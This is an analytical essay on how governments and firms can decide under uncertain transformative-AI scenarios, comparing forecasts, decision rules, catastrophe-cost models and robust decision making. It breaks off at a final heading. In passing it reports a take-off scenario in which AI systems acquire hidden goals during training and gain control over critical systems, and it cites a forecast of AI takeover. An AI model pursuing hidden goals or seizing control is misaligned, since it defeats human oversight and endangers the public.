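# How governments and firms should act on uncertain scenarios for transformative AI

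## The decision that governments and firms face

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the economy and society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. AI has not had effects that large so far. Informed people disagree about whether and when it will, and some of their estimates are decades apart. Governments and firms can't wait for them to agree. Governments write safety laws, license exports of advanced chips and run pension systems that depend on people earning wages. Firms sign long contracts for data centers, decide whether to keep hiring, and choose which products to build. Many of these choices are hard to undo, and how well they turn out depends heavily on what AI can do a few years from now.

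There are five broad approaches to this decision. One can weigh each outcome by its probability, look for policies that do tolerably well whatever happens, guard first against the worst outcome, keep options open while evidence comes in, or use liability and insurance to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. An approach that suits a government may not suit a firm.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. A broader panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) was more cautious. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver.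 The experts on average gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, where Silver puts the rise of humans. The Industrial Revolution's place on that scale is arguable, but if it belongs with agriculture, these experts think transformative AI by 2040 has about one chance in three.

### Three trajectories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides scenarios that civil servants can use to test their policies. It describes three trajectories for what AI can do by 2030. On the slow trajectory, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. On the steady trajectory, progress continues as it has, and AI is as good as most people at most cognitive tasks and better in some fields. On the take-off trajectory, progress accelerates until AI outperforms human experts at almost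 every cognitive task.

Even on the slow trajectory, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as cybersecurity. It lacks original insight, reliability on long open-ended work, and the ability to keep skills it picks up on the job. Progress slows partly because of shortages of good data and of compute, the chips, data centers and computing time used to train and run AI. On the steady trajectory, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. On the take-off trajectory, decades of scientific advance happen within years, starting in 2029. AI systems on this trajectory have also acquired hidden goals during training and have significant control over critical systems.

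All three trajectories describe capability, which is only part of what makes AI transformative. The Government Office for Science has two scenarios on the steady trajectory. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In the other, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030 and the profits mostly go abroad. So AI could transform a country without any take-off. Slow progress to 2030 would not rule out transformative AI later, because the world could move from one trajectory to another. A lull may also leave institutions less ready for a later breakthrough.

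### How far apart the forecasts are

The Office puts no probabilities on the trajectories. Other people have tried.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best humans in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would essentially be the take-off trajectory, at least a year earlier than in the British scenario.

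Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They also tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on a single method, but it relies heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company, and the group has no firm explanation yet for why its model gave the speed-up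 such a low chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, gave much later dates. The Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians don't multiply exactly.

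The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, so the gap between them is an imprecise measure of disagreement. The Institute's definition includes a cost limit and requires a majority of the panel to agree, both of which make its date later. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they wrote after METR's estimate, which the panel had not seen. But the AI Futures Project requires more skill, since its AI must beat the top experts, while the Institute's need only beat a very good professional. The cost limit and majority requirement seem unlikely to account for twenty years, so most of the gap looks like real disagreement.

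Definitions can matter a great deal in other comparisons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and researchers at the think tank RAND checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work. But the study also finds that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

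Economists have given odds for scenarios closer to the three trajectories. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists gave on average a 14% chance that the world of 2030 will most closely resemble a rapid-progress scenario and 47% that it will most closely resemble a moderate one. That leaves 39% for slow progress. AI experts gave the rapid and moderate scenarios together an average of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. But the economists doubt that even rapid progress would make AI transformative. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, a rate the country last sustained over a decade in the 1990s, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

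Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also expected it to be slower than it was. Heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to lean towards earlier dates than the panels give, though 18 months is a short record and weak evidence about whether progress will stall later. Many skeptics remain, but several well-known commentators have also moved towards earlier dates since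 METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months.

Opinions about harm diverge at least as much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Institute also cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. When it asked four leading AI models for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, their median estimate was 6%.

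### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction still central to the subject. Under risk, people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as a fire insurer does with houses. They face uncertainty when a case is too unlike earlier ones for either method to work. Transformative AI falls under uncertainty because there are no past cases of a civilization building machines that outperform its experts.

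Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of how actions lead to outcomes. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, traces the disagreement among experts to whether there is a limit to the complexity of the work that human brains can do. If there is no limit, automation will keep moving people up to harder tasks, as it has before. If there is one, machines can reach it, and wages will then collapse. People who hold these two views disagree about the model as well as the probabilities. Korinek gave each of three scenarios (business as usual, AGI within 20 years, AGI within five) a chance of more than 10%.

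The Government Office for Science goes further and holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be reduced by more data. That seems too strong for AI. One estimate by METR led several forecasters to change their predicted dates by a year or more within days. More evidence will narrow some of these disagreements, but perhaps not before governments and firms have to decide.

People can still assign probabilities, as Lifland and colleagues and the panels do. Such a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, and it can be carefully estimated and useful. But equally careful people give different probabilities, and sometimes the right action for a minister or a board depends on whom they believe.

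### One table and three rules

A small example shows when it does. Suppose a government has three options. It can carry on with present policy. It can prepare, by paying for safeguards, security and help for displaced workers while development continues. Or it can restrict now, by holding back the most capable AI. The table gives the payoff to society of each option on each trajectory.

*Payoffs to society in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented for illustration.*

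| Action | Slow | Steady | Take-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 10 | 20 | −100 |
| Prepare | 8 | 19 | −30 |
| Restrict now | 0 | −5 | −15 |

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for carrying on, −30 for preparing and −15 for restricting, so a government that follows maximin restricts now. The government doesn't need probabilities to apply the rule, but the choice depends only on each action's worst outcome. It would still restrict if the payoff of restricting on the steady trajectory fell from −5 to −29.

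**Minimax regret** also requires no probabilities. An action's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best action's payoff on the same trajectory, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. On the take-off trajectory, restricting has the best payoff, −15, so carrying on has a regret of 85 and preparing a regret of 15. On the steady trajectory, restricting yields −5 and carrying on yields 20, so restricting has a regret of 25. The largest regrets are therefore 85 for carrying on, 15 for preparing and 25 for restricting, so the government prepares.

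**Expected value** is the sum of an action's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to choose the action for which it is highest. Call the probability of take-off *p*, and let the steady trajectory be twice as likely as the slow one. Then the expected values are:

- carry on: 16.7 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- prepare: 15.3 × (1 − *p*) − 30*p*
- restrict now: −3.3 × (1 − *p*) − 15*p*

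Carrying on is best if the probability of take-off is below about 1.9%. Preparing is best between about 1.9% and 55%, and restricting now is best above about 55%.

If the economists' rapid scenario is treated as take-off, their forecasts of 39%, 47% and 14% give expected payoffs of −0.7 for carrying on, 7.9 for preparing and −4.5 for restricting. The AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for AI that beats top experts spans the upper threshold, so preparing is better at the low end and restricting is better at the high end. On these payoffs, the economists and the more moderate AI Futures forecasters could disagree about dates and still choose the same policy. Only someone nearly certain that take-off will not happen would choose to carry on.

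That last result depends heavily on the invented numbers, in which preparing leads to very small losses. If those losses were 10 units on both the slow and the steady trajectory, instead of 2 and 1, carrying on would be best up to a probability of 12.5%, and the choice would be close at the economists' 14%.

The table makes two other simplifications that could change a real decision. It gives take-off a single number under each action, although take-off might bring cures for most diseases, a catastrophe, or both. It also assumes that the government's actions don't affect the trajectory, although restricting AI might well make take-off less likely. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasts have the same gap, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not help an official much without an estimate of how far a given policy would change that chance.

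### Whose payoffs

The payoffs in the table are for society as a whole. A government is supposed to count all of them, including those of people who will never buy an AI product, while a firm counts mainly the returns to its owners. Harm to bystanders is an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A firm takes this harm into account only when laws, lawsuits or angry customers force it to.

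Governments and firms can also lose different things. A firm can lose its capital and its reputation, but limited liability generally caps its shareholders' losses at what they invested. A government can spread a financial loss across its taxpayers, but it also risks damage to public order, national security and the tax base, and its ministers can lose office.

Governments have broader powers than firms. They can tax, borrow, forbid activities and compel disclosure, though they often act slowly and know less than developers about the latest models. An AI developer can quickly stop its own training runs but not a rival's. A bank or retailer that only buys AI can't stop either, but it can choose its suppliers, how much cash it holds and how many people it trains. Ministers answer to voters, legislatures and courts for their decisions, while executives answer to directors, shareholders and lenders.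 These differences are consistent with Sarma and colleagues' expectation that an official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts would weigh security against innovation differently.

### What counts as a hedge

A hedge is an action that makes the outcome worse in the likely trajectories and better in an unlikely one. In the table, preparing is a hedge for anyone who thinks take-off is unlikely. Compared with carrying on, its result is 2 units worse on the slow trajectory and 1 unit worse on the steady one, but 70 units better in a take-off. For someone who gives take-off even odds, the same preparation is ordinary planning. A firm that buys AI because it expects to profit on the steady trajectory is not hedging either, however much it spends.

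As a practical hedge, Korinek suggests that a government introduce a small basic income now, in a form it can scale up if AI drives wages down. This policy would have drawbacks on the likely trajectories. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a universal basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, and slightly more of them opposed it than supported it. In return, the government would already have a working payment system if it needed one.

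Warnings and reports differ from hedges because issuing them requires giving up almost nothing and provides no protection by itself. Lifland and colleagues may be right to call for a pause in frontier development, but the call makes nobody safer until a company or a government pauses. The British scenarios are likewise a tool for thinking about policy. If a department responds to them by moving money, changing a rule or building up a reserve, that action is the hedge. Paying a team to monitor AI progress is a borderline case. It costs a little on every trajectory, and in a take-off it helps only if somebody with the power to act has already decided what to do when the team raises the alarm.

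## Weighing outcomes by their probability

With AI, the probabilities used to calculate expected value will often be poor guesses. The best argument for using them anyway is that every choice implies some odds. Given the payoffs in the earlier table, a government that keeps its present policy acts as if the chance of take-off were below about 1.9%. If its ministers think 1.9% is far too low, they have found a mistake in their policy or in the payoffs, which they would have missed if they had only agreed that the future is uncertain.

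Stated odds also let other people check the reasoning. Todd could score the forecasts of superforecasters and company heads only because the forecasters had written down numbers. A rough number is often enough. If a policy is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, people who believe 3% and people who believe 30% can both support it. Shulman and Thornley rely on this reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* when they use disputed estimates of catastrophic risk.

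However, a choice implies particular odds only if the payoffs are known. A minister who keeps existing policy may think take-off is likely but fairly harmless. Decision-makers therefore need to state the payoffs as well as the odds, and for a catastrophe that means putting a value on lives.

### The value of a small cut in the risk of death

Public cost-benefit analysis already weighs outcomes by their probability. Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000 in a year. They ask people directly or look at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure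 for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

If a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, a policy that cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000 lives. At $10 million per life, the policy is worth $3.4 trillion, which is $10,000 per American and more than a tenth of the country's annual output.

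The calculation applies the $10 million figure to a risk of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the usual 1 in 10,000 from which the figure was derived. The method fails for larger risks. It implies that escaping a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person, and that escaping certain death would be worth $10 million, which few people could raise. The amount people will pay per unit of risk has to fall eventually, because each further dollar hurts more as they give up more of their income.

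The method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones (2023) acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people feel the two are not equivalent and would be more cautious about extinction, which also pushes the value up.

### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States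 less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Their estimate of the benefit is much lower than $3.4 trillion because they choose cautious numbers. They assume that a catastrophe kills five-ninths of the population and value each life at $7 million. They also treat the whole benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it at 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With numbers they consider more realistic ($11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points), the benefit is over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the case doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

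The case for the package depends heavily on the assumption that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgment, and they offer no measurement to support it. On their cautious numbers, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points. That is about a thirtieth of the total if the risk over the decade is 1.85%, but nearly a third if the risk is 0.2%.

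The result is also less informative about AI than it might seem. AI makes up more than half of Ord's combined risk but at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize. Most of the money is for biological defense, which they can justify from experience. Covid-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their annual probability by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate their frequency. Still, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

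*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI and arrives at far larger sums. It assumes a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in about ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the removable risk that is left. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

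Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports the conclusion as at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

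These figures look too high by the paper's own accounting. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of reduced consumption as if they were one. With that corrected, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life.

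Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety could still be worthwhile if it reduces risk more than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $3.1 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that would pay for itself by cutting the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would cut the combined risk from the three threats they consider by 0.1 points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the same amount would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 points. These estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and neither side has the data to settle the disagreement.

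### How much risk growth is worth

Jones's earlier paper leaves safety spending out and considers whether to use advanced AI at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies at the start. Using AI is better if

(1 − chance of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The highest acceptable chance is therefore 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI). It depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling, so vast wealth adds little to an already comfortable life.

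*The highest chance of extinction worth accepting in Jones's model.*

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, but longer lives justify a much larger one. The last column assumes that AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does, so people in the model will risk the years they have in order to gain more.

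This choice depends on γ as well as on forecasts. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance, and expects AI to speed up growth but not lengthen lives, should use AI if γ is 2 and refuse it if γ is 3, both common values in economics. If AI would also double lifespans, even Amodei's 25% would be acceptable in the model. In a simpler version with γ at 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years if the extinction risk is 1% a year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction, but to stop at once if the risk is 2% a year.

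The case for large gambles is less convincing than it looks, because the model compares only using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. If a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, then showing that a 25% risk is better than never using AI does not justify accepting that risk now.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

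Jones's models contain one catastrophe of known size. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when losses might be almost unlimited and nobody knows how quickly they become improbable. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. It is about "fat tails", which means that the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse. The argument goes as follows:

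1. Let *C* be future consumption, with present consumption set at 1. The benefit of one more unit of consumption is *C*^−η, where η plays the same role as γ above. If η is 2, people reduced to a tenth of present consumption gain 100 times as much from an extra unit as people do today.
2. The amount worth giving up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of *C*^−η across all possible futures.
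3. Let *Y* be the logarithm of *C*. If *Y* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, terrible futures become improbable faster than the benefit of an extra unit rises. The average is finite.
4. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. The probability of a very low *Y* now shrinks only as a power of its distance from the center.
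5. The benefit of an extra unit, *e*^(−η*Y*), grows exponentially as *Y* falls. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite. More observations do not help unless their number is infinite.

Taken literally, this means giving up everything today for a small guaranteed amount of consumption in the future. Weitzman avoids that by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, reasoning that civilization would be dead by then. The floor depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. If η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts it at about 1% of present consumption and a λ of 1,000 at about 0.1%. The theorem is that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however many observations there are. With a floor the value is finite, but it may depend mainly on λ, which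 nobody knows. Weitzman (2011), replying to critics, was more committed to the basic idea than to its technical form.

In the main reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's way of measuring welfare makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is very expensive, so Nordhaus would treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad.

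Nordhaus also shows that fat tails alone are not enough for the infinite result. In a simplified version of the theorem, η has to exceed 1 + *k*, where a lower *k* means a fatter tail. Nordhaus estimated *k* at about 2.3 to 4.5, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of economic disasters. If *k* is 3, η would have to be above 4, but Weitzman suggests about 2.

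That evidence is weak for AI. When a country's economy collapsed in those years, other countries could still trade with it and send aid. Nor can any such record include the end of civilization. Nordhaus also uses ancient ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. Nobody has a comparable limit for the damage AI could do. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern object to Nordhaus's approach even for climate change, telling The Intercept that nobody can act as if the probabilities of extreme events were known.

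Nordhaus's best point, that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but contains no policies, applies to AI as well as to the climate. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcome, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however bad it is. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using the example of a rule on how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners first work out the distance for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the distance soon stops growing, they can stop. If it keeps growing, the answer depends on the tail, and planners can't use the calculation to decide where to build. A government could test an AI policy in the same way, by adding rarer and worse outcomes until its choice stops changing. If the choice keeps changing, the government can't rely on expected value and needs another rule, such as maximin.

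### Tiny probabilities and simple ratios

A more common objection is that invented probabilities can justify anything. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $3 billion project would therefore be worth its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. Nobody can measure such a small change, so anyone seeking the money can claim that their project would achieve it.

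The objection is much stronger when the payoffs have no limit. If only the present population counts, a one-in-a-trillion cut in risk is worth $3,400, so tiny probabilities have little effect on decisions. If trillions of possible future people count as well, almost any cut in risk can justify almost any sacrifice. This is why Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on strong longtermism, in which the loss of all future generations outweighs nearly everything else. Such a policy could mean cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, which voters would not accept.

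The experts' 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 is not tiny, but there is little evidence of how much any given policy would change it. A policy might make things worse, for instance if restrictions at home gave the lead to a less careful developer abroad. Someone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit ought to explain why an equally small chance of harm doesn't cancel it. Publishing the break-even figure, the smallest cut in risk that would justify a program's cost, would also help critics debate whether the program could plausibly achieve it.

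*Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a September blog post from the UK Government Actuary's Department that gives its author's own views, argues that a simple benefit-cost ratio can't always capture the value of transformational policies. The ratio divides a policy's expected benefits by its costs, but transformational policies are meant to change the systems and incentives on which forecasts of those benefits depend. Suppose a government plans to retrain a million office workers. The benefit depends on which jobs remain, which depends partly on whether employers respond to the retraining by keeping workers or by automating faster.

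This is a good reason not to trust a single ratio, but a weaker objection to using probabilities, since the government could estimate the benefit under each response by employers and weight the results by how likely each response is. But if officials can't list the likely responses, the weighted figure will look more precise than it is. The post recommends testing policies against a range of futures, though it notes that doing so consistently across government remains difficult.

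### The same rule with different ledgers

A government and a firm can apply the same rule to the same probabilities and reach opposite decisions, because they count different losses. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion to its shareholders, and a safeguard would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard protects $1 billion of shareholder value on average. If the firm also counts the lives of 10,000 staff and investors at $10 million each, that adds $100 million. Counting its residents' lives at the same value, the United States would put the safeguard's worth at $3.4 trillion. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, the government should want it and the developer should turn it down.

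*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers and compares when one of them would deploy advanced AI with when a planner who cares about both would. Let π be the probability that the AI is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the loss that each developer suffers in a disaster. The planner should deploy only if the AI is worth more than (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π. A developer that ignores its rival's loss uses the lower threshold (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If π is 0.9, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the planner's threshold is about 33 and the developer's is about 22. If the AI's value is between the two, the developer would deploy and the planner would wait. The gap would be far wider if the planner also counted losses to everyone outside the two firms.

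Rivalry makes this worse. In Gilson's article, Jones calls the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer reasons that the others will go ahead anyway, and that it may develop AI more safely than they would. In expected-value terms, a developer that slows down alone gives up profit and barely changes the probability of disaster.

For a bank or a retailer, extinction hardly matters to the calculation, because nothing the firm does will change its probability. The firm should focus on the probabilities that affect its own choices, such as how soon AI can do its clerks' work. A small country can't do much about extinction by itself either, but governments can act together. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion program that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile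 for a group of countries that share the cost.

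## Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

When the best policy changes with every new forecast, a government can start with a proposed policy, ask under what conditions it would fail, and then ask how likely those conditions are. One method for doing this is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes began developing at RAND in the 1990s. Analysts test strategies against many possible futures and look for those that do acceptably in most of them.

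Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the fighting would go. The modelers declined because they thought their simulations were good for insight but not for prediction. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from an untrustworthy model. Robust decision making is one answer. Analysts run a model thousands of times under different assumptions to learn which assumptions make a plan fail, so they don't have to believe any single run.

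*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. For example, an official who justifies a program for displaced workers by predicting that AGI will arrive in 2030 has to defend the date as well as the program.

### How the method works

Analysts and officials first frame the decision by agreeing on what they want, what they could do, what they don't know, and how these are connected. Suppose a country has 10 million office workers, and its government wants to be ready if AI takes many of their jobs. The government's goals are to leave no more than 300,000 people with neither a comparable job nor income support, and to spend no more than $40 billion a year on that support. Its first plan is to retrain up to a million people. It doesn't know how many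 workers AI will displace, or how many of the people it retrains will find comparable work.

Next, they test the plan against many possible futures. The table has 20, one for each combination of five levels of displacement and four success rates for retraining. In all of them, nobody finds comparable work without retraining.

*Millions of people without comparable work after retraining. All the numbers are invented for illustration.*

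| Workers displaced | 80% succeed | 60% succeed | 40% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 million | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 million | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 4 million | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.80 |

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. Retraining alone meets the first goal in eight of the 20 futures. If AI displaces two million people or more, the program has too few places and misses the goal even when retraining works well. If AI displaces one million, everyone gets a place, but retraining has to work for at least 70% of them to meet the goal. A real analysis may have dozens of uncertain inputs, so analysts use software to find these patterns.

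More retraining places would ease the shortage but wouldn't help people whose retraining doesn't lead to a job. So the government adds payments to the plan of $20,000 a year for each person still without comparable work, starting once their number passes 300,000. The revised plan meets both goals in 16 futures. In the other four, where AI displaces four million people, the payments would cost $64 billion to $76 billion a year.

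Finally, the analysts compare the trade-offs. Suppose it costs $500 million a year to keep the payment system ready. In the eight futures where retraining is enough, the government spends this money and gets nothing. Paying from the first displaced worker onward would cost a further $0.8 billion to $6 billion a year in those futures. In the four worst futures, the government could bring the cost below $40 billion by halving the payments to $10,000 a year, but that is little to live on. It could also plan a new tax, though its revenue from wage taxes would be falling at the same time. No calculation can settle this for the ministers. They may change a goal or add another option, and then the analysts run everything again.

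### A result from climate policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. The models differ in their assumptions about future population and economic growth, the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. The researchers worked out the best path for cutting emissions in each model, tested every path in all 100 models, and used minimax regret to choose among them.

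The chosen path ends carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths do so later, and 30% only after 2100. On the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and doesn't exceed 2.6°C in any model, while some other combinations of path and model reach 5°C. The fast path wins because emitting too much is worse than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and about 15 times as much when comparing the worst cases.

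When Rennels and colleagues instead gave all the models equal weight and maximized expected welfare, the best path ended emissions nearly thirty years later. They conclude that aversion to regret calls for faster cuts. But with equal weights, the path with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, and their path with the lowest average regret also ends emissions in 2050. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from details of the calculation. For example, the welfare-maximizing path could take any shape, while the others had to come from the 100 candidates.

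### Pathways and triggers

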